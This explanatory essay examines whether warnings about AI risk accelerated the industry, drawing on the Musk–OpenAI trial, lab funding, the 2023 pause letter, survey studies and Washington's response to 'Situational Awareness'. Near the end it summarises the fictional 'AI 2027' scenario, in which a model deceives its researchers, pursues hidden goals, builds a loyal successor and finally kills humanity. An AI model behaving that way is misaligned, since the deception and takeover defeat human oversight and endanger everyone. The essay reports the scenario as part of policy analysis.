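Both men had reasons to describe the founding as they did. Musk needed the jury to believe that he had given money for a charitable purpose, and a story about saving humanity from Google helped. Altman was explaining why he had refused to let Musk run the company, so it suited him to say that the founders had always opposed one-man control. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so the verdict didn't settle whose account was right.

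But the testimony matches the 2015 emails on the main point, that the founders feared what would happen if Google got to AGI first. Bostrom's book and the other warnings gave them a reason to see Google's lead as a danger to everyone, on top of any wish to beat a rival. This differs from the mechanism Marcus describes, because Musk and Altman said they believed in the danger, and they built a lab in response to it.

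The most direct testimony that fear made someone want to go faster concerns Musk's departure from OpenAI in February 2018. Josh Achiam, then a researcher there, described the staff meeting at which Musk explained that he would pursue AGI elsewhere. It sounded to Achiam as though Musk "wanted to race towards AGI" because he was very worried that anybody else who got it would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that there was no purpose in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Both accounts are in KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. Neither witness was neutral, since Musk was suing OpenAI and Achiam had a stake in it worth more than $50 million, and Brockman a far larger one. Even so, the reasoning they ascribe to Musk is the same argument Altman had made to him in May 2015, that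 somebody worse would otherwise get there first.

Musk acted on it again in 2023, when he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. He ran xAI for profit, although he told the jury that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk. One day, before the jury came in, the judge remarked to the lawyers that Musk was creating a company in exactly the same field "despite these risks".

### Who paid for OpenAI

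Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). Shortly before he stopped, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to the effective altruism movement, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over how the lab handled safety and said at the time that it expected the partnership to matter more than the extra money. But OpenAI could still spend the money on salaries and computers. At $10 million a year, the grant replaced half of what Musk had been giving, which KTVU put at $5 million a quarter.

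OpenAI came to need more money than either Musk or Open Philanthropy could afford to give. Brockman testified that in 2017 the founders realised computing power was the resource they most needed. They decided they would have to set up a for-profit company to attract top researchers and raise large sums, as Ruwitch reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, together more than forty times what Musk and Open Philanthropy had given. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the jury that his company wanted to learn about AI because Google was pulling ahead. When he visited OpenAI, he saw a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube, but no product that Microsoft could sell.

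Small donations from people who feared AI kept OpenAI going through its first few years, when it had nothing to sell. Microsoft, which was afraid of Google, paid for the large models, but it could invest in 2019 only because the lab already existed.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was at OpenAI during the argument between Musk and Achiam. Afterwards he gave Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a jackass, with an inscription urging him never to stop being one for safety. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues in 2021. Ortutay and O'Brien describe the founders as seven former leaders of OpenAI.

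Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leadership about safety and about whom to trust with it. Amodei has said that the group believed models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, but that developers would also need to work separately on alignment. The first belief made them very good at building LLMs, and several of them had been central to developing GPT-3, which established OpenAI's reputation among researchers in 2020.

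People who worried about AI led Anthropic's early funding rounds, which raised about $700 million before Google and Amazon became its main backers in 2023. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a celebrated effective altruist, led a $580 million round in April 2022, most of it from FTX. The exchange collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

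People worried about AI clearly financed Anthropic, and on a far larger scale than they had financed OpenAI. It is harder to say that a warning backfired, because Amodei and his colleagues were already building LLMs and nobody had to persuade them that AGI was possible. The safety movement gave them a reason to leave OpenAI and some of the money to start Anthropic.

Anthropic's worries about AI also slowed it down for a while. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Claude reached the public in March 2023. If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it could, the chatbot boom might have started several months sooner.

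Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, agreed in an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk that some of the major efforts to advance AI began as attempts to make it safe. That seems right for all three companies, but it doesn't show how much they added to what others were doing.

### What would have happened anyway

The technique behind modern AI first succeeded with very little help from any of these people. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their program was allowed five guesses for each picture and missed about 15% of the time, while the next best missed about 26%. Google bought their small company within months, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory at the end of 2013. Both firms could see how better image recognition would improve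 their products, so they didn't need a warning about extinction to invest in it.

Google went on to do much of the basic research itself. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, including OpenAI's. By May 2021 Google had described its own fluent chatbot, LaMDA, but it was reluctant to let the public use it. Without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, at least one very rich company would still have been working on deep learning and transformers.

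Thiel's investment probably sped up DeepMind by a matter of months. Legg and Hassabis were determined to build AGI and found other backers, including Tallinn and Musk, so without Thiel they might just have started more slowly. If they had failed altogether, some of DeepMind's best-known results would have come later. Its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and another laboratory might have taken a year or two longer to do that. LLMs grew mostly out of other research, so DeepMind's founding may have brought them forward by a few months or not at all. Warnings account for only part of any speedup, because Thiel might have invested without hearing one.

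OpenAI made the largest difference. It put much of its money into making one kind of language model bigger, and then let the public use the result. GPT-3 appeared about a year before Google described LaMDA. That gap may understate OpenAI's effect, because GPT-3 probably pushed Google to hurry, or overstate it, because Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI, and he and others like him would have gone on doing research somewhere. A reasonable estimate is that OpenAI sped up research by a year or less. Without OpenAI, the public might have waited one to two years longer for a good chatbot, since Google was in no rush to release one, and investors might have waited too.

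How much of the speed-up the warnings caused depends on whether Altman and Musk would have started a lab without them. Altman once told Musk in a message, quoted by Fortune (2026) when it became evidence, that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without Musk. But Altman was trying to placate a former partner who was attacking his company in public. Musk has also started companies in several industries without believing that his competitors threatened humanity, and he might have funded a rival to Google anyway because he disliked its lead. If there was an even chance that something like OpenAI would have appeared regardless, the warnings account for about half of the speed-up, which means public chatbots arrived six months to a year earlier because of them. The even chance is a guess, but the 2015 emails make it hard to argue that the warnings had no effect.

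Anthropic made less difference at first because it came later. By 2021, GPT-3 was already on sale and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Anthropic's founding may even have slowed AI slightly until early 2023, because OpenAI lost some of its best researchers and Anthropic held back its own chatbot. After that, Anthropic competed strongly with OpenAI and Google, which probably made both of them move faster. Most reasonable estimates of its overall effect up to the end of 2023 would fall between a small delay and a speed-up of a few months. The range is wider for later years, when Anthropic had large revenues and could attract investors who had no particular interest in safety.

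Some defenders of this history care less about timing. They argue that without DeepMind and OpenAI, AGI would have come from a trading firm or a technology company with no interest in the danger, and that it is better to get it a little sooner from people who had at least read Bostrom. Musk backed OpenAI in 2015 for the same reason, but within three years he had decided it was the wrong company to build AGI first.

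Adding the estimates for the three companies would be a mistake, because each company helped cause the next. Musk feared Google largely because it owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders learned to build large models at OpenAI. Thiel's $2.25 million may have done little for LLMs directly, but if DeepMind had never found an investor, Google could not have bought it, and Altman might have had no reason to write to Musk in May 2015.

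## The 2023 pause letter and attention to present harms

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came less than two months after Altman credited Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI. Marcus signed it and helped to publicise it.

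### What the signatories wanted

The signatories wanted the pause to begin immediately, include every important developer and be open to outside checks. If the companies didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose one. Developers and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside auditors would then enforce. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. The signatories replied that this point had already come.

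The 2023 pause letter raised both immediate and remote concerns. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace humans. It didn't use the word "extinction". Several of its requests to governments concerned nearer problems. Fortune (2023) reported that it called for watermarks to guard against deepfakes and laws making companies liable for harm caused by AI.

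The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures, including those of Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed to alert the public and probably wouldn't have done so a year earlier, before AI unexpectedly sped up. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

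### Why Marcus signed

Marcus did not help draft the letter. When he announced that he had signed it, he wondered how anyone could tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI had published so little about how it built GPT-4. But he supported the letter's spirit. A few days later, in *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that he still thought LLMs were unreliable and not close to AGI, but that they could "rip apart our social fabric" anyway because companies were releasing them so widely with so little regulation. He was especially worried about misinformation, which he feared would make the 2024 election a "train wreck", according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023).

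His beliefs in 2023 and 2026 are therefore consistent. He signed because he thought LLMs' flaws made them dangerous, and he later criticised people for saying LLMs were close to AGI. The publicity he gave the letter is harder to reconcile with his later view. Its signatories wrote of "ever more powerful digital minds" and said that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, citing the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Marcus's tweet about the letter got more than five million views, the most he had ever had. He agreed that the letter was "hypey" but didn't think this undermined the need to rein in the systems. One of his readers replied that his own position had been lost because he associated with people who talk about AGI. Marcus now complains similarly that doomers meant well but advertised LLMs.

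By the time Marcus testified to the Senate on 16 May, he was no longer defending the pause itself. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he endorsed it, Marcus answered that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said he would rather stop companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. The letter had requested nearly the reverse. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would apply to training larger models and would not affect systems already on the market. When Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause, Marcus agreed and said he had signed to call attention to how serious the problems were.

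Marcus also got Altman to talk about catastrophe, which helped a little to advertise Altman's product if a chief executive's fears have that effect. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's 2015 remark about the threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records that Marcus then told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that they should find out what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Marcus later vouched for Altman's sincerity, which he said was more apparent when sitting next to him than on television.

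### What followed the letter

Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Altman told the senators that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, so agreeing to the pause might have changed little for the company. He still rejected a "calendar-clock pause" and said that safety tests should determine when a company could train a model. Google was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released the first version that December.

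Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that executives hadn't stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He told Albergotti (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause, but had wanted people who were privately anxious about AI to feel safe saying so. By his own standard the letter succeeded. In the same interview, however, he said AGI was quite likely very close, the kind of forecast Marcus blames for helping the companies.

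The pause letter didn't lead Musk to found xAI, though the company may look like the clearest case of a warning followed by more AI. He registered it in Nevada on 9 March 2023, almost two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it to the public in July. His fear of AI may have led him to found it, since he had already given that fear as a reason for helping to start OpenAI. The proposed pause also left room for a new company, which could train any model up to the level of GPT-4 without breaking it.

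Much of the money was also committed too early for the letter to have prompted it. By June 2024, Salon reported, OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft and Anthropic $4 billion from Amazon, while xAI had just raised $6 billion. Microsoft had committed about $10 billion of its total in January 2023, two months before the letter. Amazon's investment and xAI's funding came after it, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation than the warnings, which is that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI and the resulting rush made others worry about it. The letter may still have contributed, since some investors might have taken Bengio's fear as a sign that the technology was valuable, though those who had tried ChatGPT had less need of his opinion.

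The letter had more influence on politicians. Tegmark credits it with helping to bring about Senate hearings. The day after he testified, Marcus instead emphasised ChatGPT, telling Bloomberg Television that Congress was acting "only six months after ChatGPT made it big", ITPro Today reported. Both explanations are plausible. Senators would probably have held a hearing on ChatGPT without the letter, but Hawley might not have asked three witnesses whether companies should stop.

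Blumenthal's reaction to the proposed pause gives Marcus's argument some support, because a proposal to slow down led a senator to argue for keeping up. He said that the world wouldn't wait, that "we have adversaries that are moving ahead", and that a flat stop would mean sticking our heads in the sand. When asked about the perils of a regulator, Altman first mentioned the danger of slowing American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress. But Blumenthal also said that there had been many classified briefings on AI in the Armed Services Committee, to which he belonged, so he didn't need the letter to start thinking of AI as a contest with other countries.

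### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but Marcus did not.

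The sentence reached officials quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, and governments met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, so the statement may have strengthened an interest he already had. The countries at Bletchley, which included the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they didn't agree to limit such AI.

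President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests, but it let the training continue. The warnings of that spring were one influence among many. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, had added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

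The warnings therefore probably helped bring about a summit and some reporting rules, which slowed AI very little. There is even less evidence that the warnings sped AI up, because Musk had registered xAI and Microsoft had made its largest investment before either warning appeared. Any effect on the date of AGI was probably too small to detect.

### The complaint about distraction

Marcus also charges that melodrama draws attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography. This charge doesn't depend on whether the warnings sped up AI. Critics said much the same in 2023 about the pause letter he signed. According to VentureBeat, they thought it stirred up unhelpful alarm about hypothetical dangers at the expense of real ones. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* connected the letter with longtermism, the view that improving the distant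 future is among the most important things people can do now.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote begins with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that criticised the biases and environmental costs of LLMs, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* explains. Its main authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, replied that AI was already causing harm and that this harm came from the choices of particular companies. They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the flood of synthetic media. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds distracted from these problems and made the products sound better than they were.

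The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had already called the second half of that complaint "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a technology's inflated promises and so helps to advertise it. A reader of Marcus's March essay used the word for what doomers do, and said it obscured "contemporary heinous threats".

After the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disagrees and argues that existential risk deserves serious discussion too. Britain's House of Lords later took a position between the two. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, though a Lords committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

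The pause letter is a weak example of what these critics feared, because its signatories asked for watermarks and liability laws as well as a pause. The extinction statement is a better example, because a newspaper reported it under a frightening headline and didn't mention fraud. But a person can hear a warning about extinction without losing interest in fraud, or may become more suspicious of AI in general. Two political scientists tested which of these happens.

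### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

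Hoes and Gilardi put each participant in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

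Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read the existential headlines should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

The headlines mostly didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. They did make people more worried about catastrophe, raising the rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But the rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could have been chance.

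One result in the second study supported the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to pass by chance alone. After they adjusted for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the threshold, with a P value of 0.051. The third study used a larger sample, and each person rated every statement instead of a random selection. This time the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be noise. The earlier drop was probably due to chance, though a small effect of that kind remains possible.

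Participants in every group of the third study, including the group that had just read about the end of humanity, thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. They worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Of these, only misinformation is on the list Marcus gave in March.

An important limitation of the experiments is that people can rate every danger on a questionnaire nine out of ten. Distraction is more likely when they have to choose between dangers. Participants also read five headlines once and answered straight afterwards, whereas Marcus is complaining about years of publicity. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

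### Whether the warnings make people want regulation

A later study suggests that a longer and more personal warning can have a larger effect, at least on people who come to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, and there was no comparison group. The share who wanted the risk to be a global priority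 rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise.

Extinction may be one of the least effective subjects for persuading the general public to support AI regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that the 2023 extinction statement and similar warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. The same research included a test of messages on 1,063 people. According to a summary by CFG, a European think tank, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

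Many people believe the warning without treating it as urgent. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken around the start of June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. Most of the voters who named AI therefore don't think extinction is likely, and must be worried about something else.

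These findings are awkward for Marcus, because a warning that barely affects voters' priorities is unlikely to be distracting them from deepfakes. The findings are also discouraging for anyone who gave the warnings in the hope that fear of extinction would create public pressure to slow AI down, since little such pressure had appeared by the summer of 2026.

### Lawmakers and newsrooms

Marcus could accept all of this and still be right about decision-makers. A Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and an editor who sends a reporter to cover a warning about extinction may have nobody left to investigate a fraud ring, even if readers worry equally about both. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'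 attention.

To find out, someone could count the hearings, bills, grants and news stories about fraud and deepfakes before and after May 2023. They would also have to estimate the number there would have been without the extinction statement, which is difficult because ChatGPT was making every kind of AI story more common. A newspaper might have doubled its coverage of deepfakes and still have printed less than it would have without the statement.

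Warnings about long-term risk don't seem to have distracted senators from present harms at the Senate hearing of May 2023. The senators had heard about the pause letter, and Blumenthal had Altman's old remark about humanity's continued existence in front of him, but they asked mostly about elections, copyright, privacy, jobs, children and local newspapers. One asked who would own a song in the style of Garth Brooks. Near the end, Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he thought appropriate, and Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". However, the hearing took place two weeks before the extinction statement, so it can't show what effect that statement had.

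Bletchley is a better example for the critics, because Sunak's government built the summit around the most advanced models and their most extreme dangers. Even there, Vice President Kamala Harris used the subject to talk about present harms. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day, she asked whether a woman threatened with explicit deepfakes by an abusive partner wasn't also facing an existential threat. Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, covered fraud, discrimination and the labelling of synthetic content as well as the most powerful models.

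A week after his own testimony, Marcus had described a different way for present harms to go unaddressed. In *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, a set of slides for a talk, he imagined a bleak future in which people concerned with "AI safety" and people concerned with "AI ethics" couldn't agree on which risks to tackle, and Congress "gave up in disgust". In that version, both camps are to blame. Congress did pass very little AI legislation in the next two years, but in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, and requires online platforms to remove them. So Congress acted on one of the three harms Marcus says the melodrama obscured, after two years of loud talk about extinction, and it had passed no comparable law about extinction itself. It might have acted sooner if it had heard less about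 extinction, but Congress is often slow for other reasons.

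## "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" in Washington

Marcus says doomers helped convince the White House that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival. If forecasts of imminent AGI had that effect, two long texts are the most likely cause, because people close to power read them. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published the essay series "Situational Awareness". In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, published the scenario "AI 2027" with four co-authors. Both texts warned that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and could be disastrous. But Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win a race to build it, while "AI 2027" described a race that ends with everybody dead.

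### How Aschenbrenner got to 2027

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in *Situational Awareness*. He thought OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he attributed much of this progress to two trends. Companies were using about three times as much computing power each year to train their best models, and better algorithms were making each unit of computing power about three times as useful. Together, these trends produced a roughly tenfold gain every year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so if both trends continued, the gain by the end of 2027 would be about 100,000-fold, similar to the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

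He expected a similar jump in ability, which would produce a model that could do an AI researcher's job. Many copies of that model could then work on AI day and night, and he thought they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards.

The arithmetic is more reliable for computing power than for ability, because nobody knows how many tenfold gains separate a high-school student from a researcher. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) picked out several lessons, including that "you should never bet against deep learning". Marcus had already offered to bet large sums against it, and he thinks making LLMs bigger won't fix their trouble with reasoning and facts.

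### The case for a government project

In *IV. The Project*, an essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

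His first reason was that superintelligence would decide wars, so the country that got it even a few months early might have a decisive advantage. He also argued that start-ups couldn't protect it from Chinese spies, who would steal the finished model, and that no chief executive should control such a weapon. Finally, he said competing companies would be tempted to rush past safety problems, whereas a national project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to solve them.

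Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he was predicting the project, not recommending it. But he also called it the only sane option, so he was recommending it too. His essays were a warning in the sense that he worried about losing control of superintelligence. Marcus's accusation of an own goal doesn't fit him, though, because he wasn't trying to slow American AI down, and if his essays made officials hurry, that was close to what he wanted.

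In "Situational Awareness," Leopold Aschenbrenner expected officials to act after a terrifying demonstration of AI's abilities, or after learning that China had infiltrated the AI companies, rather than because of essays. He compared their likely response to the first weeks of Covid, when the country ignored the threat and then suddenly shut down. In his main historical example, the atomic bomb, a warning also had little effect at first. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, Fermi waited months to get only $6,000 for his research, and Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

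### Aschenbrenner's fund

Alongside the essays, Aschenbrenner launched a fund to invest in AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. By the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. This is closer to the mechanism Marcus describes than anything that followed the 2023 pause letter, because Aschenbrenner forecast that AGI was near and investors gave him money to act on the forecast.

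Most of the fund's money went into shares of listed companies, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. When a fund buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. The fund's investments in a few start-ups, including Anthropic, probably helped those companies more, although Anthropic was raising far larger sums elsewhere.

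### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, put AGI first among its 32 recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

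The commissioners could have got the idea from Aschenbrenner. He had published his essays five months earlier, and Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, had recommended them online in September. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to protect such a programme from spies, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years but that it "hit the mainstream" with his essays. Readers of a post by Larks on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Aschenbrenner had probably influenced the commission, though one suspected Ivanka Trump's recommendation mattered more.

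Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, gave a different reason for it. He told Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that when he "put this idea on the table" he had warned his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner. The commission's chapter on technology draws on a hearing from February 2024, four months before the essays came out, and its discussion of chips and data centres doesn't cite him. Kuiken's comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme aren't evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence either, because Americans have used both for decades to argue for funding.

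The commission kept the race to AGI but also left out much of what Aschenbrenner wanted to go with it. Its AGI recommendation includes no protection against spies, no proper chain of command and no ability to pause for safety. When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he conceded that there were risks along the way but said that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. Aschenbrenner's essays may well have made AGI respectable enough to put at the top of the commission's list, but nobody has shown that they did.

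They had little evidence that China was racing. One of them, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that it was (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). But Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only in its recommendations. The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), describes the United States as the leader in AI models and quotes the chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, as saying that Chinese firms were at least two years behind.

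Congress has not created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a "Genesis Mission" and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI and government data for scientific research. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essays against events up to May 2026 and found most of the technical forecasts he examined on track. Most of the political ones had failed so far, with no merger of the companies, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. Aschenbrenner's deadline for the project hasn't passed. But if his essays influenced Washington as much as Marcus's argument requires, it is odd that Washington has done so little of what he described.

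### The two endings of "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo published "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025. He wrote it with the successful forecaster Eli Lifland, the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander, who turned their material into a story.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can speed up its own research. By early 2026 its models help it improve algorithms about 50% faster than it could without them. In March 2027 it develops a model that writes software better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies of the model and progresses about four times as fast as normal. By September another model is better than any human at AI research as a whole, and progress is about fifty times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. Chinese spies have stolen one of the earlier models, so China's leading project is only about two months behind.

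OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that the newest model has been deceiving them and has goals of its own. Somebody leaks this to a newspaper, and the story splits when a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

In the "race" ending, the committee continues because China is so close behind. The model designs a more powerful successor that is loyal to it, and people give the successor more and more authority because it gives good advice and seems obedient. By 2030 it no longer needs people and kills them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, who catch the model lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of Americans end up with enormous power. "AI 2027" says it isn't recommending the second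 ending as a plan either.

"AI 2027" warns against a race. Yet in the second ending, OpenBrain can slow down only because the government has given it the computing power of its American rivals, which keeps it ahead of China. A reader who already wanted to beat China could accept everything in both endings and conclude that America needed a bigger lead. Landau-Taylor predicted this kind of backfire when he wrote that a government persuaded of AI's importance would build it for itself.

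### The changing dates

The title "AI 2027" made the forecast look more precise than it was. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had chosen 2027 as an especially likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, was already 2028, and some of his colleagues expected it later. When critics later noticed that his estimates had moved, Kokotajlo replied that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", as Transformer reported in *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*.

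His estimates then moved in both directions. Starting in December 2025, he and his colleagues published forecasts for an earlier milestone, AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

| When he gave the estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
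| December 2025 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |

The second half of the table can't be compared directly with the first, because the programming milestone should come before AGI. But between December and April, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for the programming milestone more than a year earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

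Marcus responded to the November change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was an overstatement, because Kokotajlo had said "around 2030" and stressed his uncertainty, which implies roughly even odds of AGI this decade. Marcus was right that the country shouldn't plan around a single date, but the November forecast was itself revised five months later.

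### Whether "AI 2027" was marketing

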